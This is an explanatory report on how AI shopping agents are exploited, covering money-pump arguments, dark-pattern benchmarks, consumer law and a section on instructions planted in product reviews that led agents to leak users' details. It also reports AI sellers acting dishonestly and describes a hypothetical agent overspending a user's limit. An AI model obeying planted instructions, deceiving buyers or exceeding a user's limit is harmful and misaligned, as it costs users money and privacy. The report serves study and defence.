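# Protecting naive AI agents from exploitation in markets

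## How inconsistent preferences cost an agent money, and what protection changes

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that takes actions for someone as well as answering questions. Some agents use their user's money to book travel, reorder supplies, haggle with sellers or trade securities, and the user may see the result only afterwards. The counterparty in each trade is a shop, a private seller or possibly another program, and some counterparties will take as much from the agent as they can.

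Human shoppers run the same risk, and lawmakers, banks and exchanges have built protections for them, such as rights to cancel, reversible card payments, and pauses in trading when prices fall too fast. It is unclear how many of these still work when software does the buying. Protection may also make agents less likely to become consistent. According to an old argument in decision theory, agents with inconsistent preferences lose money, and the losses push them, or the people who build them, toward consistency. Preventing the losses may remove that pressure.

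### The money pump

A coherent agent is one whose choices fit a single consistent ranking of outcomes, so that an observer can describe it as maximising expected utility. Expected utility is a weighted average. A bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an expected value of £3 (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4); replace the pounds with numbers for how desirable the agent finds each outcome, and the same sum gives expected utility. Four conditions on an agent's preferences together guarantee that such a description exists:

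- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still prefers A when both options carry the same added chance of some third thing.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B for it, and some other gamble between them is worse.

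Suppose an agent choosing headphones prefers model A to model B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences violate transitivity, and no set of utilities fits them, because u(A) > u(B) and u(B) > u(C) imply u(A) > u(C), which contradicts the agent's preference for C over A. The agent owns A and will pay $2 for any swap to a model it prefers. A counterparty can therefore trade it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, collecting $2 each time. The agent accepts each swap because it gets a model it likes better, but it ends up with A again and $6 less. Since its preferences haven't changed, the counterparty can repeat this cycle, known as a money pump, and take $60 in ten rounds.

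An agent that knows all three offers in advance can limit its loss to $2. It sees that accepting the second offer would lead it to accept the third and end up with A again, $6 poorer, so it stops after the first swap and keeps C. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a version that also works on agents with foresight. The counterparty first asks for $2 to let the agent keep A. If the agent refuses to pay, the counterparty offers B, and then C if the agent refuses B. The agent reasons backward. At the last step it would take C over A, so at the middle step it would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first step it is therefore choosing between B and A less $2. It prefers A even after the fee, so it pays $2 to keep what it already had. Shopping agents seldom know what a seller will offer next, so the simpler pump is the greater practical danger.

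Whether current models have preferences like these depends a lot on what they are asked. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose among assets with different returns and risks. The models ranked the assets with near-perfect transitivity, but changing an option's position in the menu, or adding a plainly worse third asset, could change how strongly a model favoured one asset over another. Models are less consistent on questions of taste and morals. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven models on jokes, moral dilemmas and factual comparisons, and found inconsistencies that random noise around one ranking could not explain. In a runaway-car dilemma, one model would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than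 an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suspect that such a model holds several rankings, each consistent, and switches between them from answer to answer. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), models' choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of 60 sets of moral vignettes. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with choices that fitted a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

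*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports an experiment in which four models, among them Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, chose between two gambles and, in separate sessions, named a selling price for each. Choice and price disagreed 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. If an agent would also buy at the prices it names, a counterparty could sell it the risky gamble at the higher price, swap that for the safe one it prefers, and buy the safe one back at the lower price. The experiment did not test this, but *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites 2025 work by Chadwick and colleagues on building money pumps against language models with intransitive preferences.

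Reasoning before answering seems to help. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that models that reason first comply better with the four conditions, while models that answer immediately often fail basic ones. According to Andrews, the evidence that coherence also grows with scale is contested. No agent spent a real user's money in any of these tests of choice, so they show a weakness that a counterparty might exploit, but not how much anyone has lost because of it.

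### Inconsistent, deceived or disobedient

Suppose an agent pays $90 for a laptop charger when a $40 one would have done, even though nobody lied to it. Its preferences may be inconsistent. It might have chosen the $60 model over the $40 one for speed, then the $90 model over the $60 one for the brand, yet it would have chosen the $40 charger over the $90 one if offered that choice directly.

If the seller did lie, and the agent believed the listing's claim that cheap chargers ruin the battery, then the $90 was well spent given that belief. A perfectly coherent agent would have made the same purchase, because coherent beliefs can still be false. Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that people usually exploit one another through false beliefs or ignorance rather than cyclic preferences, as when fraudsters lie to their victims or informed investors profit from ignorant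 ones. AI sellers may well do the same. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found that sellers running on GPT-5.1 behaved dishonestly by default in simulated markets where they knew more than their customers.

An agent's beliefs can also be inconsistent with one another, with no seller involved. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of logically related events and computed the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the answers. They found substantial incoherence, which irrelevant details in the question could increase tenfold. This problem is closely related to the money pump, but different from being lied to about batteries.

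The remaining possibility is that the agent disobeyed. The user had set a limit of $50, and the agent exceeded it because it cares more about fast charging than the user does. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts gives an example of this in a footnote to *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). A user refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the user's AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. An AI that always values red balls more on Tuesdays is coherent, and nobody has fooled it, but it is spending the user's money on its own preferences.

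A naive agent is one that counterparties can exploit because its preferences are inconsistent or because it is easily misled. Removing cycles from an agent's preferences does not stop it from believing every listing, and fixing either problem does not make it obedient.

### From losing money to becoming coherent

An agent's losses lead to change only if someone responds to them, and Grace sees three ways this could happen. The agent may notice that its preferences are losing it something it values, and revise them. Its makers may revise them, by design or by keeping whichever versions perform best. Or coherent rivals may outcompete the agent. Grace's example is an assistant that buys a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week, but has agreed not to use the morning classes, which are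 the membership's only advantage over the $5 version. An assistant that prefers more money to less has a reason to fix this, and so does its maker.

The makers' route probably matters most for a shopping agent, because the company that supplies the agent (the agent provider) can retrain it, while the agent usually cannot retrain itself. Selection pressure toward coherence is the advantage coherent agents gain, by any of these routes, when people decide which agents to keep, copy, fund or improve.

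Grace does not claim to know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices between lotteries, after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) roughly describes the conditions under which the pressure would change an agent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences. It must also treat the loss as a reason to change, instead of concluding that losing money is fine because each step was fine. Finally, the realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority, and protection affects this last condition.

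The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that the argument has the mathematical backing its users suppose. They often cite "coherence theorems", meaning supposed proofs that any agent which cannot be described as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse, by its own preferences, than another available to it. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examines the theorems usually cited and finds that none proves this. Money-pump arguments do concern exploitation, but they need further assumptions, and Thornley thinks the argument for completeness fails. An agent might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. A counterparty could then get it to trade the egg and dollar for the album, and the album for the egg alone. The agent can prevent this by never taking an option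 worse than one it has already turned down. If it can foresee the offers, following this rule never requires it to act against its preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also denies that rationality requires coherence.

One critic, commenting under *There are no coherence theorems*, finds completeness quite reasonable and asks for a realistic example of a powerful, economically useful system without it. Other critics reply that an agent following Thornley's rule fills in its missing preferences as it goes along. Thornley accepts a short proof that an agent whose preferences run in a cycle is open to a money pump, so the headphones example, with its $6 loss, still holds. But it doesn't follow that every departure from expected utility costs money, and a provider that wants to stop losses need not make its agent coherent in every respect.

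Bales grants more than Thornley, suspecting that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is only to predict behaviour, but still rejects the conclusion that advanced AI will act as if maximising expected utility. Nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. It is also unclear whether developers would want full immunity, which takes computation and training effort that could have gone into, say, a better understanding of financial markets, and which has no benefit if the exploitation never happens. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles, yet companies keep operating. Bales adds that the prediction would be empty anyway, because some utility function fits any behaviour. An agent that pays a penny a time to go from apple to banana to carrot and back may just want each fruit at that particular moment. Grace had already answered this last point by arguing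 that the pressure depends on the agent's actual preferences, and applies if those conflict, however an outsider might excuse the behaviour. Bales leaves room for a weaker claim, that the risk of exploitation pushes AI some way toward coherence, most strongly where that risk is serious.

### A formula for the loss

How serious the risk is depends on the market as well as on the agent. A simple formula keeps the two apart. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data:

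monthly loss = n × p × c × (1 − r)

Here n is the number of exploitative encounters in a month, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, c the loss per success, and r the share of that loss the user recovers. If an agent meets 50 attempts a month, falls for one in five, loses $20 each time and recovers nothing, its user loses 50 × 0.2 × 20 = $200 a month. If the same agent moves to a market where it meets 10 attempts a month, loses $5 each time and recovers half, the monthly loss falls to 10 × 0.2 × 5 × 0.5 = $5, even though the agent is just as naive (p is still 0.2).

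Each kind of safeguard works mainly on one factor:

| Safeguard | Factor | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted intermediary, such as a marketplace that screens sellers | n | Keeps exploitative offers away from the agent |
| Ban on dark patterns (page designs that push a visitor into a choice) | n | Removes some attempts at the source |
| Spending limit | c | Caps what one success, or a run of them, can take |
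| Circuit breaker (a pause when prices move too far too fast) | c | Cuts short a run of losing trades |
| Refund rights and chargebacks (reversed card payments) | r | Return money after the event |
| Loss-sharing rules | r | Make the provider or payment firm bear part of the loss |
| Better training of the agent | p | Makes the agent harder to exploit |

Two safeguards don't fit the table well, because they can stop a sale after the agent has fallen for the offer. One is a rule that the user must approve a purchase, and the other is a mandate, a signed record of what the user has allowed the agent to buy. Both lower p for the agent and its safeguards combined, but don't make the agent itself less gullible. In a permissionless market, any person or program can enter and no operator can normally reverse a trade, so nobody can limit n and r is close to zero.

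The formula also treats its factors as independent, although they can affect each other. Counterparties who learn that an agent pays up will come back more often, so a high p can raise n. An average c also doesn't show whether the agent had many small losses or one ruinous one.

To cut the loss from $200 to $5 by improving the agent alone, its provider would have to reduce p from 0.2 to 0.005, or one successful attempt in two hundred. The protected market cuts the loss to $5 even though the agent still falls for one attempt in five. With that protection, would the agent, its provider or a rival still have enough reason to reduce p?

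## Testing an agent against manipulative websites

To reduce p, the chance that an exploitation attempt succeeds, a provider first has to measure it. Researchers do this by building or altering websites to be misleading, sending agents to shop on them, and counting how often an agent does what the site was designed to make it do instead of what the user asked.

### How to measure p

Suppose an agent's task is to buy a bouquet for under $30. The tester runs the agent on a clean site to check that it can do the task at all, and then on the same site with one manipulation added, such as a pre-ticked box for premium shipping. Since nothing else changes, a consistent difference in the agent's behavior must come from the manipulation. In *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026), for example, the clean and misleading versions of a task differ only in a chart.

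Each run gets two scores, one for whether the agent bought a suitable bouquet and one for whether it paid for the shipping. The scores are separate because an agent can buy the right flowers and still pay for the shipping, or it can get stuck and buy nothing, which avoids the charge but doesn't help the user. People who don't know about the traps also attempt the tasks, and their results show whether a user would be safer shopping alone.

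If the agent pays for premium shipping in 45 of 100 runs with the ticked box and in 5 of 100 without it, the box raises the rate by 40 percentage points, and p is about 0.4. The standard error of that difference is √(0.45 × 0.55/100 + 0.05 × 0.95/100), or about 5 points, so 100 runs per condition are too few to distinguish this agent from one with a p of 0.45.

### DECEPTICON

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) contains 700 tasks built around dark patterns. Language models generated the websites for 600 of them, and each of these tasks has a matching version without the dark pattern. The other 100 use saved copies of real pages that already contained dark patterns. They have no matching version because the researchers could not remove the pattern from a real site. An agent can avoid every pattern and still finish the task.

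The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a simple program that lets a model see and click on a page. They also tested two existing browser agents, one running Claude Sonnet 4 and the other OpenAI's o3. On the clean sites, every agent completed at least 98.7% of tasks, and none took the actions the manipulative patterns were meant to encourage. With the patterns in place, the agents fell for 59.6% (o3) to 78.5% (GPT-4o) of them and completed only 20% to 37% of tasks. On the real pages, they fell for 55.0% to 71.4% of the patterns. The 200 people who tried the tasks fell for 31.0% on the generated sites and 33.4% on the real ones.

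The rates on the generated sites varied by category:

| Category | Example | Agents that fell for it | People who fell for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Hiding prices so that shoppers cannot compare them | 85.7–100% | 44.0% |
| Social proof | A notice that many people are viewing an item | 60.0–94.1% | 17.7% |
| Urgency | A countdown timer | 50.0–87.5% | 22.7% |
| Sneaking | An unrequested item in the basket | 50.0–86.2% | 54.5% |
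| Forced action | Pressing the visitor to open an account first | 45.5–72.2% | 33.8% |
| Misdirection | A question with a double negative | 47.4–65.6% | 23.3% |

Obstruction worked best on agents, followed by social proof. Cuvin and colleagues suspect that agents are so used to following instructions that they obey pop-ups people ignore. Sneaking fooled agents and people at nearly the same rate, and the o3 agent missed hidden extras slightly less often than people did.

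More capable models did worse. In one family of open models, Qwen2.5-VL, the rate of successful manipulation rose from about 40% for the smallest version to 73.7% for the largest. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from about 38% to 71.2% when its reasoning allowance grew from 256 tokens (word fragments) to 16,384, while o3 stayed at 67% to 70% regardless of reasoning effort. In one task, the agent had to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up warned that air fryer B would soon be gone. With the small allowance, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose a different one. With the large allowance, it also closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the promotion might point to a good product, and bought B.

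### Weak agents can look safe

Some of that rise may occur because weaker agents often fail at the task before a dark pattern can affect them. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested six agents on TrickyArena, a set of four mock websites they built (a shop, a streaming service, a news site and a health portal). Faced with a single dark pattern, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average. Skyvern fell for 72.3% and Agent-E for only 12.1%, but in 66.3% of its runs Agent-E avoided the pattern and also failed the task. The researchers watched recordings of 50 such runs by the three weakest agents. In most of them, the agent froze at the pattern or failed before reaching it, for instance by never getting to the checkout page with the unwanted warranty.

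A tester who counts those runs as resistance will underestimate p. It is better to count only the runs in which the agent met the manipulation and responded to it. In DECEPTICON, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the small reasoning allowance finished 16.4% of tasks and fell for about 38% of patterns, so in at least 45% of its runs it did neither. Longer reasoning may have made the model easier to manipulate, as in the air fryer case, but it may also have helped the model get far enough into the task to meet the manipulation.

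Ersoy and colleagues also tried several patterns at once. One agent ignored a political advert when it was the only pattern on a news site, but clicked "donate now" when three pop-ups appeared as well. Testing one pattern at a time makes it clear which one affected the agent, but probably understates the danger of real pages, which often combine several. The paper cites a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and its foreign counterparts, which found that nearly 76% of the websites and apps examined had at least one possible dark pattern and 67% had several.

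### People and agents on live websites

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on real websites. A browser extension inserts a dark pattern into a live page as it loads, so the agent uses an actual retailer's or airline's site with one false element. The benchmark has 313 tasks on 55 sites and covers nine types of dark pattern. The researchers compared five agents with 29 people, 25 of whom believed that the patterns came from the sites themselves.

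People fell for 32.5% of the patterns and the agents for 31.7% to 37.6%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Both were good at resisting open pressure, such as guilt-inducing buttons, but did badly when the design concealed something. On average they avoided only 11% of the hidden-information patterns, 29% of preselected options and 45% of trick wordings.

The human rate in SusBench is almost the same as in DECEPTICON, but the agents did about twice as well, although several of the underlying models were the same. The choice of patterns probably explains much of this difference. SusBench has no category for obstruction. Its fake popularity claims may promote an offer the task doesn't call for, such as a free trial, which an agent can decline. In DECEPTICON, such a claim can favour one of the products the agent has to choose between. The agents avoided more than 92% of these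 claims in SusBench but fell for most of them in DECEPTICON.

The software around the model also matters. Agents that saw only screenshots fell for about a third of pop-up adverts, because they missed faint close buttons that other agents could find in the page's code. But agents that also read the code were often worse at spotting adverts disguised as ordinary buttons. Their software sometimes cropped out the small "Advertisement" label above the button. A value of p therefore applies only to the combination of model, software and trick that was tested.

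The 29 people were young, well educated and frequent online shoppers, and they knew they were in a study. Guo and colleagues warn that other people might do worse, which would make the agents look better by comparison.

### Steering an agent without lying to it

A shop can influence an agent just by arranging true information. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed three models a page of eight products in two rows, and randomly varied each product's position, badges, price, rating and number of reviews. From the choices they estimated how attractive each feature was. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge added 1.060 to a product's score, while price subtracted 1.623 times its logarithm. A price rise of m cancels the badge when 1.623 × ln(1 + m) = 1.060, which gives m = 0.92. A seller with the badge could therefore charge 92% more and sell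 just as often. The other features convert in the same way:

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from bottom row to top row | about double the price | about double the price | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | about +33% | +67% | about +25% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |

A "sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chances of being chosen. Allouah and colleagues also had a second model rewrite one seller's product description to appeal to the buying model, without inventing features. On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points.

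Unlike badges and reviews, which can be evidence of quality, a product's position told the models nothing about quality because the researchers had shuffled the products. Telling the models to ignore position still made little difference.

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on nine mock marketplaces, where each task has one best product. The marketplaces steer agents by changing what they see first, how prominent it is, and when costs appear, but never falsify a price or a feature. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time without steering and 17.3% with all eight kinds of steering switched on. Sponsored placement alone cut the rate for GPT-5.6-Sol, at low reasoning effort, from 100% to 63.3%. In a catalogue of 2,112 products, the same model's rate at high effort fell from 90% to zero. In all 50 of those runs, it stopped on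 the first of 88 pages of results and bought an acceptable product instead of the best one.

Paid placement seems to matter less when the agent can easily see every option. In *SovereignPA-Bench*, Liu (2026) gave 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download) six options per task and found that sponsored labels and urgency banners barely changed their choices. Adding two "recommended" form fields that the service did not need had a much larger effect, raising the share of runs in which an agent gave away unnecessary personal details from 2.4% to 58%.

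### Instructions planted in the page

Some manipulation is meant only for machines. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it does not always distinguish between them. If a product review contains a sentence addressed to AI assistants, the agent may treat it as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The sentence can be in plain view, in small print, or hidden in the page's code. A human shopper would ignore it or never see it, so comparing agents with people is less useful here than it is for dark patterns.

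The test otherwise works the same way, with a harmless version of the page as the control. Liu planted instructions in the top review of a more expensive option. Some told the agent to book that option, some to add an extra, and others to pass on two of the user's personal details. A requested detail reached the seller in 41% of attempts, compared with 0.7% when the review contained no instruction.

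### Warnings and checks

Warning the agent helps only a little. Cuvin and colleagues added definitions and examples of dark patterns to the agents' instructions, which lowered the rate at which agents fell for them by an average of 12 percentage points. Even when Ersoy and colleagues told agents exactly how to avoid a particular pattern, the agents still fell for it 43% of the time.

A separate checker model that flagged the pattern did better, cutting the rate by about 29 points in DECEPTICON. That figure is too optimistic because DECEPTICON assumed the checker always identified the right category. Real models tested as detectors spotted the pattern in only 63% to 73% of tasks.

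In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a checker model to approve or block each click, penalizing it ten times as much for approving a deceptive click as for blocking a good one. This reduced deception by 53.8% in tests on mostly small models. However, too much caution can keep an agent from completing its tasks. With a weak checker, one agent fell for none of the traps, but its task completion dropped from 43.5% to 35.5%. With a stronger checker, it fell for 1.5% of the traps and completed 58% of its tasks.

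Li and colleagues' software makes the agent write down the user's requirements before browsing and gives it a tool to check, before paying, that it has searched enough and resolved any missing facts. In the large catalogue, GPT-5.6-Sol's rate of best purchases rose from 0% to 80% with the software. The rate was 13.3% when the agent received similar advice only as a written instruction. The full version took 2.6 times as long to run as the ordinary agent, which raises costs for a provider that pays for computing time.

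### Gullible or inconsistent?

To test for inconsistent preferences instead of false beliefs, the tester has to remove the deception. The tester keeps every description true and identical across trials, and changes only things that should not matter, such as the order of the options or the wording of the request.

To look for cycles, the tester offers the agent every pair from a set of products. Six headphone models make 15 pairs and 20 groups of three. An agent with one consistent ranking produces no cycles. An agent that chooses at random produces cycles in an average of five of the 20 groups, because two of the eight possible results for a group's three pairs are cycles. The tester shows each pair several times and in both orders, to separate stable cycles from occasional slips and from a habit of choosing whatever comes first. To see whether the cycles cost money, the tester can give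 the agent a balance and charge it for each swap.

None of the shopping tests described above checks for cyclic preferences. The results would probably depend on the product, since models are more consistent about financial assets than about moral dilemmas. An agent comparing prices may therefore be fairly safe from the simple money pump, while an agent choosing a sofa for its looks may be less safe.

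Shopping agents fail simpler consistency checks. When Allouah and colleagues offered products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheaper one about 9% of the time. The effect of position is also a kind of inconsistency, because an agent with a fixed ranking of eight products would pick the same one wherever it appeared on the page.

The order in which a request lists features also affects what an agent buys. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Sol for a product that was best on two features, such as low weight and long battery life for a laptop, and changed only which feature came first. Of the products it had looked at, the agent bought the one that was best on the first-named feature in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. This is weaker evidence of incoherence than a cycle would be. The agent's explanations show that it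 took the order as a sign of what the user cared about most, so it may have misread the request instead of changing its own preferences, though the user gets a different product in either case.

### How a test can mislead

Results go out of date quickly. At low reasoning effort on CAVEAT's general shop, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought the best product under steering. GPT-5.5 bought it 11.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Sol bought it 51.7% of the time, rising to 90% at high effort. Even a minor update can change an agent's weakness. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from preferring the bottom row to preferring the top, so a provider that had tested the preview would have guarded against the wrong bias.

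CAVEAT also seems to contradict DECEPTICON on whether capability helps, and Liu agrees with CAVEAT, finding larger models more faithful to the user. Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. DECEPTICON counts how often the trap works, so an agent too weak to reach the trap scores well. CAVEAT counts how often the agent buys the best product, so a weak agent can score badly even when nothing steers it. But GPT-5.6-Sol already bought the best product every time in the shop without steering, so its improvement under steering from 51.7% to 90% with more reasoning must reflect greater resistance, not just competence. For current models, the newer evidence is the better guide, at least where the agent can find the relevant facts by looking harder.

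An agent might also recognise a mock shop as a test and take more care than it would on a real site. Cuvin and colleagues checked this only indirectly, by giving one model, GLM-4.5V, the same sites at three different web addresses. It fell for 66.7% of the patterns at an ordinary-looking address and 65.0% at one that openly announced a trick. This is some evidence that GLM-4.5V did not take more care when the address gave the test away, but a more capable model might. Live sites with inserted patterns, as in SusBench, give fewer clues, although four of the 29 human participants still suspected the researchers of planting them.

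Finally, most of these tests record only whether the agent fell for the trick. In SusBench, an agent fails a hidden-fee task if it never opens the text that reveals the fee, however small the fee. Suppose one agent falls for 10% of attempts and loses $200 each time, while another falls for 40% and loses $5 each time. The first has the better score but loses an average of $20 per attempt, compared with $2 for the second. To know what an agent will cost its user, a tester has to record the amount lost in every run, including the rare large losses that an average over a few dozen runs can easily miss.

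## Which consumer rights survive when software does the buying

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a dishwasher. The agent finds one for $400 marked "last one in stock", stops comparing prices and orders it. In fact, the shop has dozens, and a rival sells the same model for $320. In Cuvin and colleagues' tests, urgency tactics like this worked on agents at least twice as often as on people.

The user has overpaid by $80 and may want to return the dishwasher for a refund. Refund rights raise r, the share of a loss that the user recovers. But lawmakers wrote most of these rights for a person looking at a page, and in this case software made the purchase without anyone seeing the page.

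### Whether the purchase binds the user

In the US, a shopping agent can almost certainly make a binding contract for the person using it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form contracts. The term covers any program that a person uses to start or answer a transaction without reviewing each step, and a shopping agent probably qualifies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Section 14 of the act allows a binding contract even when programs act on both sides and no person reviews the deal. Similarly, under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person being bound.

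A user who gave the agent a card and told it to buy a dishwasher will find it hard to deny that the purchase was theirs. A US appeals court took a similar view in the summer of 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, which makes the shopping agent Comet. On the evidence it had, the court treated Comet's users as the ones entering Amazon's systems, lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry report in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). The case concerned an anti-hacking statute, so it only indirectly supports the same view of contracts.

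The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also lets buyers cancel some mistaken orders. If someone orders ten dishwashers instead of one from a shop's automated system, and the system offers no chance to prevent or correct the error, the buyer can cancel by promptly telling the shop and returning the goods unused. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this rule may also let users cancel purchases made by their agents. Companies cannot remove the rule by contract, which gives them a reason to add confirmation prompts and limits on purchase size.

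The act, however, covers only an error that an individual makes when dealing with the other side's program, so a mistake by the user's own program may not count. The false stock notice fits the act even less well. The agent entered the order correctly, so a screen asking it to confirm one dishwasher at $400 would have given it nothing to correct.

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, adopted a model law on automated contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. It is meant mainly for contracts between businesses. Under it, using an automated system does not make a contract invalid, and the system's actions count as those of the person who uses it unless the parties agree otherwise. Under an optional article, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. The article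 might help a household whose agent ordered 400 dishwashers, but probably not one whose agent ordered a single dishwasher at a high price.

English law has no equivalent of the US act, but courts judge agreement by how each side's conduct looks from the outside, and a completed order looks like acceptance whether a person or software placed it. EU law requires member states to allow electronic contracts and leaves most other questions to national law.

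A rule in the EU and the UK could release the user from the contract entirely. An online shop must get the consumer to acknowledge explicitly that the order creates an obligation to pay, usually with a suitably labelled button, or the contract does not bind the consumer. It is unsettled whether an agent can give this acknowledgement for the consumer, according to *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, which presents a July 2026 paper by the law professor Christoph Busch for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank. If an agent cannot, the user need not pay for the dishwasher, but neither would a user whose agent had bought a fairly priced one from an honest shop. Busch wants lawmakers to clarify when contracts made through agents are valid, because businesses cannot otherwise build such services with confidence.

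### Misleading a buyer who never saw the page

In the EU and the UK, a false claim about a product is generally unlawful if it is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision", such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise have taken. The average consumer is an imaginary human who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The EU's highest court has accepted that this human may have cognitive biases.

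The average consumer in the legal test is hypothetical, so a regulator does not have to find anyone who believed the shop's false notice that only one dishwasher was left. The page is open to the public, and an ordinary shopper might well hurry to buy after reading the notice. The shop has therefore probably broken the law even if every visitor that day was a program.

The test works less well when people and agents react differently. If a notice is so crude that most people would ignore it, a court may find it harmless to the average consumer, even though most agents obey it. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the average agent would not be a stable standard to use instead, because agents vary too much, even between versions from one company.

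When a practice targets a particular group of consumers, EU and UK courts judge it by its likely effect on the average member of that group. A court could treat people who shop through agents as such a group and ask whether the practice was likely to change what they end up buying. This would stretch the rule, which lawmakers designed with groups such as children in mind.

The idea of a transactional decision is also hard to apply here. The user decided to delegate the purchase before the page loaded, so the shop could argue that its notice affected no decision by a consumer. Malloch and Rust (2026), in *Custobots and consumer law*, ask whether this test and the average-consumer test would still be appropriate in a market where agents deal with agents. The best answer to the shop is that if it treats the agent's click as the user's decision in order to claim a debt of $400, it must also accept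 that its false notice caused a decision by the user.

General contract law may help too. In the US and England, a buyer can usually undo a contract that the seller obtained through a false statement. If a human assistant had read the notice and believed it, the employer could rely on the assistant's mistake. Software is not legally an agent in that sense, so a court would have to extend the principle to cover it.

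The user would still have to show that the notice made a difference, which may be easier with software than with a person. An expert could run the same agent many times on the page with and without the notice, as researchers do when they measure p. This test would require the provider to have kept the same version of the model and someone to have kept a copy of the page.

US federal law uses a standard similar to the average-consumer test. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and if it matters to their choice. A 2022 report by the commission's staff listed false low-stock messages among common dark patterns. Both documents are about human shoppers, so they show only that such a message would be deceptive if a person read it.

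In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher argue that rules on advertising, disclosure and trademarks all assume that a person is deliberating somewhere in the transaction. They propose standard labels, checked by outside auditors, that would show which sources an agent consults and whether it favours affiliated sellers. They would also let users move their preferences and purchase history to a competing agent, and turn automation off for purchases with personal or political meaning. These measures would help people choose and control their agents, but would do little to stop shops from lying to agents that are loyal to their users.

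### Disclosures, withdrawal and refunds

The right to withdraw from a purchase without giving a reason survives best. In the EU and the UK, a consumer who buys goods online can usually withdraw from the contract within 14 days of delivery and get the price back. Suppose an agent reads a stock notice and pays $400 for a dishwasher that sells elsewhere for $320. The user can usually return it even if the notice was true or only the agent read it. If the return costs $30, the user can buy the same model elsewhere and recover $50 of the $80 overpayment. Returning a $25 kettle to save $5 would not be worth the postage.

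The user also has to notice the problem in time. An unwanted dishwasher is easy to notice, but someone whose agent places 60 small orders a month may not check each one. For services, the 14-day withdrawal period starts when the parties make the contract, so it can end before the user knows the contract exists. The right of withdrawal doesn't cover hotel bookings for fixed dates or most travel tickets, so it gives little protection against an agent that books the wrong trip.

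Rights over faulty goods also survive well, because they depend on the condition of the dishwasher. Under EU law, however, a consumer who expressly and separately accepted a defect the shop disclosed, such as a scratched door, cannot complain about it later. If the agent accepted the scratch, the user faces the same uncertainty as with the acknowledgement of the duty to pay.

US federal law gives no general right to return something bought online. The Federal Trade Commission's three-day cooling-off rule covers sales made at the buyer's home or at temporary locations such as hotel rooms. An American user who cannot prove deception therefore depends on the shop's returns policy or a card dispute.

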